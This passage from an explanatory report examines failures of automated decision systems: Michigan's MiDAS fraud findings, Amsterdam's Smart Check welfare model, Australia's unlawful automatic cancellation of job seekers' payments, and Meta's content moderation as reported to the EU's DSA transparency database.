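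Many people had little chance of answering in time. According to an earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS went back over six years of claims, so it sent questionnaires to people whose benefits had ended long before. Some went to dormant online accounts, and in some cases the system sent none. The form did not warn claimants that failing to answer would count as fraud.

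After a finding, claimants had 30 days to appeal. MiDAS then automatically billed them for the overpaid benefits, interest, and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If people did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, received a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She had not answered a questionnaire in her online account. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving letters unread, because she was no longer seeking benefits.

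### Who chose the rules, and who made the findings

According to one of its own witnesses, the agency had exclusive control of the logic trees. The software company FAST Enterprises coded them. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, which the staff saw as too punitive. But CSG had also recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions, for an examiner to review. Under that plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, so agreeing would still have been easier.

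The agency was less sure which findings MiDAS had made. The system recorded a name beside each stage of a case, or the word "batch" if the software had acted alone. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, had three fraud findings against her. After reviewing her file, the agency's official witness concluded that an examiner had made them. But the record showed "batch" beside the decisive steps, which took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

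The results of Michigan's system should have been easier to see. FOX 17 (2016), citing a state audit, reported that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the auditor also found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. This low rate was a strong warning, but it does not mean that 92% of all fraud findings were wrong, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015.

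### What Michigan's reviews found

A first review of 22,427 cases found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The agency then reviewed the rest. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures for people who had been penalized for fraud and had not appealed.

| Original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
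|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

The total share follows from the other two, and amounts to about 44,000 reversals. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Other findings were reversed because they relied on averaging quarterly wages, a method the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with some staff involvement, traced 72% of reversals to averaging. The agency reversed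 such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't, so some of these reversals reflect a lack of evidence either way.

Having a person involved may explain some of the gap between 85% and 44%. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so investigators may have received the stronger ones. Staff could also make findings using the same logic trees as the software, which would explain why so many of their cases failed too.

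### The lawsuits

Michigan settled an early federal lawsuit by suspending collection and agreeing to review the findings. It later passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on mismatches identified by a computer.

Compensation took longer, with a state court giving final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that about 3,000 people share the money. The agency had at first estimated that the automated findings affected more than 40,000 people. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge congratulating the lawyers on full compensation for the people they could represent, given limits set by the Michigan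 Supreme Court.

Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs did worse in federal court, where the trial judge refused to let them sue on behalf of a larger group. In 2023 an appeals court dismissed their claims against two agency supervisors, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. It held that no earlier case had clearly established that notices and appeal rights like these were inadequate, but it did not decide whether the notices and appeal rights were constitutional. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending.

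### A score without reasons, a finding without an official

Michigan's new law is based on the assumption that a person's involvement makes a fraud finding safer, but the Dutch case suggests that this depends on what the person knows and is allowed to do. A Dutch official looked at every application the model selected and could clear it, but did not know what had raised the score. Once a small error was found, the rules favoured a claim for full repayment. In Michigan's fully automated cases, there was nobody who could have noticed that a claimant had never opened the questionnaire.

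The two agencies also differed in what they did not know. Michigan's agency had chosen its rule and had it in writing, but it learned how often the rule was wrong only from reviews that ended two years after it had switched off the automatic findings. The Dutch department knew that its model selected files, but it gave its regulator a wrong answer about one of the indicators. Amnesty reports that the department had not assessed the model's risks to human rights before using it.

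Such omissions were not unusual in Europe. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amnesty has warned that Denmark's fraud algorithms put welfare recipients at risk of discrimination and excessive monitoring, according to Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). Amsterdam, by contrast, spent years trying to make its algorithm unbiased.

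### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a model that would let it investigate fewer welfare applicants but find problems in a larger share of them, while avoiding bias and outperforming its caseworkers. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as income, assets and housing, but not gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it reached its scores. If an application scored above 0.56, Smart Check flagged it as worth investigating. Investigators could then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home.

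The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. The following figures come from the city's results for the original model, which Lighthouse obtained.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
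| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

Whether this is unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. They were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be investigated needlessly, but the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The city decided to equalize the rate of needless investigations because it wanted both groups to bear that burden evenly.

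The city could not have equalized all three rows just by adjusting the model's treatment of one group. The second row is the first multiplied by the third, so for Dutch applicants, 35 flags times 40% gives 14 wrong flags. If the model flags two groups at different rates but wrongly flags the same number per 100 in each, the share of flags that are wrong has to differ. Lighthouse found that the gap in that share grew when the city corrected the model.

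The correction changed how much each past case counted in training. The city gave cases that had deserved investigation more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less weight otherwise. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. Before the change, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards, the rates for the two groups were nearly equal.

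From June to August 2023 the city tried the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated if necessary, and a third decided on the benefit. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating.

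The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data will tend to label too many applications suspicious. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold could have fixed the excess flagging, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

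Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in late November 2023, but the model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still includes the earlier claim that it is fairer and more accurate than staff.

The test had weaknesses. Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months for comparison. When the city later reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the corrected model differed somewhat from the published ones. Still, the city had decided beforehand which errors to count, and it found out within a three-month pilot that the model did not do what the city wanted.

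## Australia's automatic cancellation of job seekers' payments

Software that follows the law can stop doing so if the law changes and the code is not updated. In April 2022 the Australian Parliament changed "must" to "may" in a rule for cancelling unemployment payments, so an official had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate for each person. The software kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure. By July 2024, 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully.

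The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) was responsible for the policy and the computer system. Services Australia paid the benefits and had the power to reduce or cancel them. Contracted organizations known as providers set most job seekers' tasks and recorded whether they did them. Much of the evidence about what the two agencies knew comes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the office that handles complaints about federal agencies.

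### Demerits, zones and the third failure

Australians on unemployment benefits usually have to complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for a set number of jobs. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these tasks through the Targeted Compliance Framework. Its stated aim is to penalize only people who repeatedly miss tasks without a good reason. The process works roughly like this:

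1. A job seeker starts in the green zone. If she misses a task without a valid reason, her provider can record a demerit, and she moves to the warning zone.
2. After three demerits in six months, the provider interviews her to check whether her tasks suit her. If they don't, the provider changes them, and she returns to the green zone with no demerits.
3. After five demerits, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds her capable of doing her tasks, she enters the penalty zone.
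4. In the penalty zone, one failure without a reasonable excuse costs her a week's payment, and another costs her two weeks'. A third failure ends the payment altogether.

A job seeker whose payment is cancelled has to wait four weeks and then apply again. At 2025 rates, a job seeker with a partner received A$715.10 a fortnight, so the wait would mean losing at least A$1,430. Unemployment payments were already below the poverty line.

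Officials at Services Australia checked what providers reported about people in the penalty zone. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report on the case, the agency investigated 18,170 alleged failures from April 2022 to July 2024. It rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, most often because of a medical condition or confusion about the requirement.

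These officials were deciding only whether the person had a reasonable excuse, so the 27% override rate is weaker evidence than usual that human review was working. If an official recorded that someone had no excuse for a third failure, the system cancelled the payment immediately, without anyone considering whether to cancel it.

### From "must" to "may"

Until 8 April 2022, this sequence matched section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. If someone had persistently failed to do their tasks and had no reasonable excuse, the decision-maker had to reduce or cancel the payment. The amendment that took effect that day gave the decision-maker a choice. For example, if a job seeker missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but turned up later the same day, an official could now decide that cancelling her payment would be inappropriate.

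The act lets the head of the department, called the secretary, use computer programs to make social security decisions, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. The cancellations were unlawful either way, because neither the software nor the officials considered whether to cancel.

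DEWR counted 985 of these cancellations, and some people lost their payments more than once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but on average 16% of people in the same employment program. About a quarter of all those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

On 24 September 2024, DEWR paused cancellations under a separate rule, which applies to people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of a notice. A further 45 people lost their payments automatically after DEWR had decided on this pause, because it did not control the software well enough to stop all the cancellations.

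### What the policy and legal teams assumed

DEWR's policy team thought the amendment would only give existing practice a better legal footing, and instructed the department's lawyers to draft it on that basis. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the policy team "thought legal [team] understood how processes, which included automation, operated". The legal team thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied. The lawyers never considered how the amendment would affect automated cancellations, and according to DEWR it was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

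The policy team therefore knew that software cancelled the payments, and the legal team knew that the new wording did not support automation, but nobody combined the two facts. The hypothetical housing agency had the same weakness.

Services Australia came close to finding the problem a year before the law changed. When it saw the draft bill in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and told DEWR that a meeting was "critically important". After the two agencies met on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns in the records the Ombudsman saw, and it could not produce any record of its own analysis.

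The Ombudsman partly blames haste, because the amendment was a small part of a large bill that the government introduced a month after the meeting. But the amendment took effect more than ten months later, so both agencies had time to look at it again.

The government's explanation of the bill should also have raised doubts. The government said it intended no changes to processes, but also that officials could decide not to cancel a payment if the penalty was "otherwise not the appropriate response to the person's failure". Such a broad power is hard to reconcile with software that always cancels payments.

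### Why the quality checks missed it

Two agencies with several layers of quality control missed an error that was present in every case. Checkers usually compare decisions with a standard, and here the standard contained the error. A checker might take 50 cancellation files and ask whether each person had a third failure, whether an official considered their excuse, and whether the system then applied the right penalty. All 50 files could pass, and because the same step was missing from all of them, none would stand out from the rest.

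DEWR tested its software before each release to see whether the code followed the business rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anyone also tested the business rules against the statute. Most of DEWR's other checks covered individual decisions, such as whether a provider had been right to record a demerit.

Services Australia had a quality system that was supposed to identify decisions with no basis in legislation, and a team to investigate cases of serious harm to customers. The Ombudsman thought neither was likely to have found the error, because the agency assumed that its automated cancellations were lawful. Under its agreement with DEWR, Services Australia only had to provide "case studies" when required.

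Complaints from job seekers were unlikely to fill this gap. In the template letter that the Ombudsman examined, Services Australia told the recipient that she had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement but gave no details about her case. Instructions for seeking a review were in small print at the end. To object on the right ground, she would have had to know that the statute had changed and that the official had not considered the new question.

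The 2022 act that introduced the discretion also required DEWR's secretary to issue a safeguard, the Digital Protections Framework, which would set binding rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias in digital employment services. DEWR drafted the framework in 2022 and 2023 but put it on hold to wait for a government-wide approach to automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later.

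### Ten months from discovery to pause

Outside lawyers finally noticed the problem while advising DEWR on something else.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without announcing it |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finish their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman's office |
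| 26 February 2025 | The secretary tells a Senate committee |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR starts contacting the people affected |

The department took almost six weeks to formally request legal advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but thought the draft advice of March 2024 gave it enough reason to act. In the Ombudsman's view, the department had passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, about 350 of the 985 happened after the lawyers raised the problem.

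DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) gives a shorter history, in which it "became clear" in July 2024 that the cancellations might be invalid. The department may have reached its conclusion then, but the lawyers had first raised the problem in September 2023.

In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters warning job seekers that their payments might be cancelled if they failed again, seven months after DEWR had paused those cancellations. DEWR does not appear to have updated its guidelines for providers until June.

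### What Deloitte found inside the system

In December 2024 the government hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, to check whether the whole framework worked as the law and policy intended, and Deloitte concluded that it could not confirm that it did. Its *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes an organization that had many documents about its software but could not use them to connect a decision to the law.

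The department gave Deloitte documents listing more than 370 business rules. The documents did not consistently link the rules to a section of the act or a policy. They also mixed rules about job seekers, such as when someone should receive a penalty, with technical rules that staff had added over the years to keep the system running. There was no full diagram of where the system or a person made a decision.

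If a job seeker disputed an outcome, staff had to work backwards from the records and the software to find out what had happened. This made it harder for courts and other outside bodies to review decisions, and slowed the handling of complaints.

If every rule had carried a reference to the law behind it, someone could have searched for section 42AF(2) in April 2022 and found the instruction to cancel payments after a third failure. But the agencies believed that nothing had to change, so they would have had little reason to search. A routine check of all the linked rules after each amendment would have taken place regardless of what they believed.

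Deloitte also received no records of human decisions, although the law required the secretary or a delegate to make certain discretionary ones. Services Australia's procedures do require an official who finds no reasonable excuse to record an explanation and the evidence, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman viewed recordings of four such investigations. But DEWR, which had overall responsibility, could not show Deloitte that anyone had exercised discretion lawfully or consistently.

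### Errors dating from 2018

The department found other errors in the system between July 2023 and May 2024, which affected 1,326 people in total.

| Error | Introduced | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| The system kept people in the penalty zone too long | 2018 | 1,165 |
| People entered the penalty zone while an assessment was still pending | 2018 | 88 |
| People stayed in the penalty zone after the removal of a demerit that had put them there | 2023, by the repair of an earlier error | 73 |

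Suppose a man enters the penalty zone on 1 March and meets all his requirements for three months. He should be back in the green zone in early June, where he would get at most a demerit for missing an appointment. If the system still lists him in the penalty zone, missing the same appointment can cost him a week's income.

Deloitte objected to calling these errors IT defects because the code did what its designers had specified. The designers had misunderstood or badly translated the policy in 2018. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's IT staff identified the larger of the two original errors in April 2020, so Deloitte's report that both went undetected for over five years is not quite right. DEWR later told the Senate that it had misjudged the error at the time because it had suspended job seekers' obligations during the pandemic. It recognized the error's effect only in July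 2023. About 1,280 people received a total of $1.23 million in repayments for the errors in the table.

In late September 2024 the department found another error. People were supposed to have 28 days to get back in touch, counted from the notice to reconnect, but the system counted from the earlier notice of the original failure, so they had two days fewer.

Deloitte attributes much of this to the original design, years of hasty modifications, and limits on the department's funding. Many of the people it interviewed doubted that the department had found every flaw.

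### The faulty references in Deloitte's report

Deloitte's report of 4 July 2025 also contained errors, and the firm reissued it on 26 September to correct citations, reference list entries and the summary of a court case. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists the latest corrected version, dated 3 February 2026.

Generative AI reportedly contributed to these errors. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte revised the $440,000 report because of multiple AI-related errors, and a senator called for a full refund. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists "the use of AI in the report" as a topic of a hearing on 9 October. Five days later, Deloitte (2025) apologized to the department and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review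 and oversight processes. The apology does not mention AI, so it does not establish how the errors arose.

Deloitte maintains that the September corrections did not affect its findings. The main findings are more credible because they draw on the department's documents, interviews with its staff and an examination of the code, and because they criticize Deloitte's own client. DEWR also conceded to the Ombudsman that, in both 2018 and 2022, it had not sufficiently translated the law and policies into decision-making and the IT system.

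### The contrast with Robodebt

Robodebt was an earlier Australian scheme that claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their annual income, much as Michigan's agency averaged quarterly wages. The scheme went ahead even though officials had been warned that this method was unlawful. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes a passage in which the Commission treats Robodebt as an example of what can go wrong when, among other failings, "concerns are suppressed".

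The early part of the cancellation case looks different from Robodebt because there is no sign that anyone at DEWR knew before September 2023 that the cancellations might be unlawful, although advocacy groups had long warned about the dangers of automating these penalties. By March 2024 the case more closely resembled Robodebt, since the department had draft legal advice and continued to cancel payments for more than three months. The outside lawyers had raised the problem only two months after the Royal Commission published its findings, so the department had good reason to take the warning seriously.

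### Compensation for decisions nobody made

DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. No official had considered these cases at the time, so its reviewers had to work out, up to three years later, what one would have decided. By 1 December 2025, they had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received a total of about $873,000, an average of roughly $1,445.

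If the reviewers applied that test consistently, about two-thirds of these people should not have lost their payments. The exact share is uncertain because the reviewers often had little information about people's circumstances at the time. Still, the estimate suggests that considering each case would have changed many outcomes.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. In the Ombudsman's view, an unlawful cancellation remains unlawful even if a proper decision might have had the same result. People who disagreed with the department's review had to find old evidence themselves, and those with other losses, such as fees for missed bills, had to make a separate claim. In its first letter, DEWR did not tell people when the cancellation had happened.

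The second report also raises doubts about the earlier decisions that led to the cancellations. From July to September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the job seekers it assessed after their fifth demerit were not capable of doing the tasks in their plans. The main reason was information the job seeker had not disclosed before. DEWR's own checks removed 17% of the recorded failures that had put someone in the penalty zone. These figures come from cases the agencies examined and do not show how many of the 964 people should never have been in the penalty zone.

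### The return of some cancellations in 2026

During 2025 DEWR paused the framework's remaining payment reductions and cancellations while it reviewed their legality. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the government promised money in December for compensation and for human decision-makers, who would consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment. The Point (2026) put the funding at $44 million.

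By August 2026 the department and Services Australia had agreed on a protocol for who does what, and whom to consult, when the law changes. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), the department's new secretary, announced that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until the necessary safeguards were in place, which was expected in the first quarter of 2027. The human decision-makers will need better information than officials had before, since the Ombudsman found that providers' notes on job seekers were often minimal and generic.

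Two other parts of the framework returned on 26 October 2026, so the department can again suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work and cancel payments to people who don't reconnect within four weeks. These cancellations affect far more people than the cancellations that started the scandal. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports more than 80,000 of them in a single year before the pause.

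Critics and the department disagree about how much harm these cancellations do. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* argues that many people who don't reconnect have found work or started studying, and that they receive up to four messages before they lose the payment. Earlier departmental data showed that a large majority reported being employed three months later, but the remaining minority may have needed the money. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, objects that the department can again cancel payments without human oversight.

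Duggan had made the restart conditional on successful testing of the software and better guidance for decision-makers. The Digital Protections Framework, a safeguard Parliament had required more than four years earlier, was not ready when the cancellations resumed. DEWR had consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses.

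## Content moderation on Facebook and in the EU's database of decisions

Large online platforms make far more automated decisions than a benefits agency. Facebook reported 184 million decisions to restrict posts or accounts in the European Union in the second half of 2025, or about a million a day (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). Losing a post usually matters much less than losing an income, but at this volume one wrong instruction can affect many people before anyone notices.

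### Prediction and matching

Content moderation means finding and restricting posts that break the law or a platform's own rules. Software does this by prediction or by matching, a distinction that *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) takes from earlier research.

Prediction relies on a classifier, a model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden posts. It scores each new post on how likely it is to break a rule. A platform might remove every image that scores 0.95 or more for nudity, send those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a human reviewer and leave the rest alone. If it lowered the upper threshold to 0.90, it would remove more forbidden images without human review, but also more paintings and medical photographs.

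Precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is the share of forbidden posts that the system caught. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported a precision of 96%, a recall of 52% and an accuracy of 100% for its automated moderation in the EU. Accuracy can be this high when recall is low because most posts break no rules. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million are forbidden, and the system removes 520 of them plus 22 permitted posts. It has missed 480 forbidden posts and made 502 mistakes in total, so its accuracy is about 99.95%.

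In matching, once a reviewer has decided that an image is forbidden, software converts it into a short string of data called a hash and stores the hash in a bank. The software then compares other images with the bank and acts on any match, without a new judgment about whether the image breaks a rule. In effect, the platform decides about every future copy when it adds the first one. This is a sensible way to deal with terrorist videos that people upload repeatedly, provided the first decision was right.

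### One cartoon in a matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed the post 16 months later, when software matched it with an image in a bank meant for content related to criminal organizations. Only three people had viewed the post, and nobody had reported it.

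The case reached the Oversight Board, a body that Meta, Facebook's owner, created to review its content decisions. According to the Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake, even though Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. Software then removed identical copies of the cartoon. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (98%).

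These successful appeals did not correct the bank because each one concerned a single post. When a reviewer agreed with a user, the reviewer restored that user's post, but the image's hash stayed in the bank and the software kept removing other copies. Taking the image out of the bank required a separate decision.

Meta had a system to prompt that decision. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team around the time the Colombian user's post came down. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the image. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people who judge content about it. Reviewers had concluded 210 times that the cartoon was allowed, and the engineers had a warning that something was wrong with the entry, but nobody connected the two facts and acted on them.

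The user in the Board's case lost his appeal. Meta kept the cartoon down but changed its reason from the policy on dangerous organizations to the one on incitement to violence, and later conceded that both decisions were wrong. The Board only hears users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals, so the 210 people who got their posts back had no reason to go there. If reviewers had granted every appeal, the cartoon might have stayed in the bank longer.

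After the Board selected the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts. It told the Board how many removals there had been but did not allow the Board to publish the number, arguing that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems. Outsiders therefore know that there were 215 appeals but don't know, even roughly, how many removals there were.

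### Why Meta would not publish error rates for its banks

The Board asked Meta to re-examine any banked image that attracts many successful appeals, to set time limits for removing mistaken entries, and to publish error rates for its banks under each content policy. At the time, Meta mostly audited individual banks and could not easily combine the results into an error rate for a whole policy.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the first request in part. It explained that it had no single team in charge of its image banks that could introduce one solution everywhere. Some teams managing established banks already identified images with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals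 so that someone can review it again.

Meta did not state what numbers would trigger the pause. If the trigger were ten successful appeals and a success rate above 50%, the circuit breaker would have paused the cartoon's entry after ten or eleven appeals, since 98% of the appeals succeeded. The circuit breaker would do less for an image whose owners rarely appeal.

Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that figures for one component could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a reasonable point about the final outcome for users who appeal, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the rates, because in the cartoon's case the later step corrected 210 posts without fixing the cause of the errors.

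### The breast cancer post

An earlier case involved a different failure, in a classifier trained to find nudity. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. The classifier removed it. Facebook's rules, which also applied to Instagram, expressly allowed such pictures to raise awareness of breast cancer, but the software had failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image.

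The bank had applied a correct rule to an image that a person had misjudged. In this case, the written rule contained an exception that the software could not reliably apply, so Facebook enforced a stricter rule than the one it had published. Facebook also knew less about this error. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* reports that the company learned of it only through the Board. Facebook restored the post in early December, after the October awareness campaign had ended.

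Facebook argued that it didn't matter whether software or a person had removed the post, and wanted the Board to consider only the outcome. The Board disagreed. In January 2021 it recommended that Facebook tell users when automation had removed their content, and that it continuously check a representative sample of automated removals. Such a sample would include posts by people who never appeal, which an alarm based on appeals would miss.

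Meta improved its detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, over 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 items that the software would previously have removed. Meta does not report how many of these the reviewers allowed, so it is unclear how many of the removals would have been mistakes. Still, the Brazilian post appears not to have been an isolated case.

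### Meta's estimate of its mistakes and its change of course in 2025

Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024. In January 2025 it published an estimate, covering its moderation as a whole, that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes.

Meta announced that it would narrow its automated scanning from all violations to illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would wait until someone reported a post. It also planned to raise the confidence threshold for removing content automatically.

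Facebook's later EU figures show high precision and much lower recall, as one would expect from a high threshold. They do not prove that the change reduced mistakes, because Meta's estimate and the EU figures may cover different regions and kinds of decision, and Meta produced both. A higher threshold for classifiers would not have kept the Colombian cartoon up, because the cartoon matched the image in the bank.

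The new approach did not rule out large-scale mistakes either. In June 2025, after administrators complained of many wrongful suspensions, Meta acknowledged that a technical error had affected some Facebook groups.

Platforms must now report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which might help reveal errors like the one with the Portuguese text. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 in their reports for the second half of 2025. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead of by language. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads, a gap so wide that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

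### What platforms report to the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms that restrict a user's content or account to give that user a statement of reasons. Platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The obligation applied first to the largest platforms and extended to smaller ones in February 2024.

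The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields of a statement. The most relevant ones are these:

| Field | What the platform enters |
|---|---|
| Restriction | For example, removal, reduced visibility or account suspension |
| Ground | Illegal content, or a breach of the platform's terms |
| Facts and circumstances | Free text of up to 5,000 characters |
| Source | A notice from outside, or the platform's own initiative |
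| Automated detection | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated |
| Language of the content | Optional |

If software finds a suspicious post and a reviewer removes it, the platform should enter "yes" for automated detection and probably "not automated" or "partially automated" for the decision. The database has no fields for the classifier's score, the threshold, the matching bank or the result of an appeal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database also omits the restricted content and the user's options for challenging the decision, because those concern only the user.

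In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed a total of about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or roughly 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

This percentage covers decisions about product listings as well as people's speech, so it doesn't show what share of decisions about speech is automated. Google Shopping filed more than a billion statements in the database's first 100 days, 68% of the total, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023). In November 2023, Google Shopping's most common reason for a decision was promotional text laid over a product image. If a shopping service that files half of all statements relabeled its decisions from fully to partially automated, the overall share would fall by 50 percentage points, even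 if employees reviewed no more listings than before.

### Comparing the database with the platforms' own reports

Platforms also publish regular transparency reports with their moderation totals. The two sources should cover the same activity, so researchers can check one against the other.

A 2023 study by Trujillo and colleagues compared all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own most recent reports. Facebook had reported that software removed 94% of the unpaid content it took down, and Instagram 98%. In the database, however, both platforms labeled nearly all their decisions "partially automated" and none fully automated.

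TikTok's figures differed in the opposite direction: 45% of removals were automated in its report and 95% in the database. X reported using automation for 74% of its actions on accounts and 37% of those on content, but marked all its statements in the database as not automated. The periods overlapped only partly, which could explain some of the differences, but hardly why X marked no statements as automated.

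The researchers suspect that Meta chose "partially automated" because people check the accuracy of its systems. They object that a removal should count as fully automated if nobody takes part in it. By that standard, the removals of the Colombian cartoon were fully automated until someone appealed. On a looser reading, Meta could have called them partially automated because a person had once put the image in the bank.

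The Commission standardized the transparency reports from July 2025, and in 2026 Trujillo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram still marked no decision as fully automated. X still marked almost all of its decisions as not automated, although it reportedly made them the same day users posted the content, which the researchers consider implausible. The number of decisions also often differed between the reports and the database. The following figures cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

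| | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
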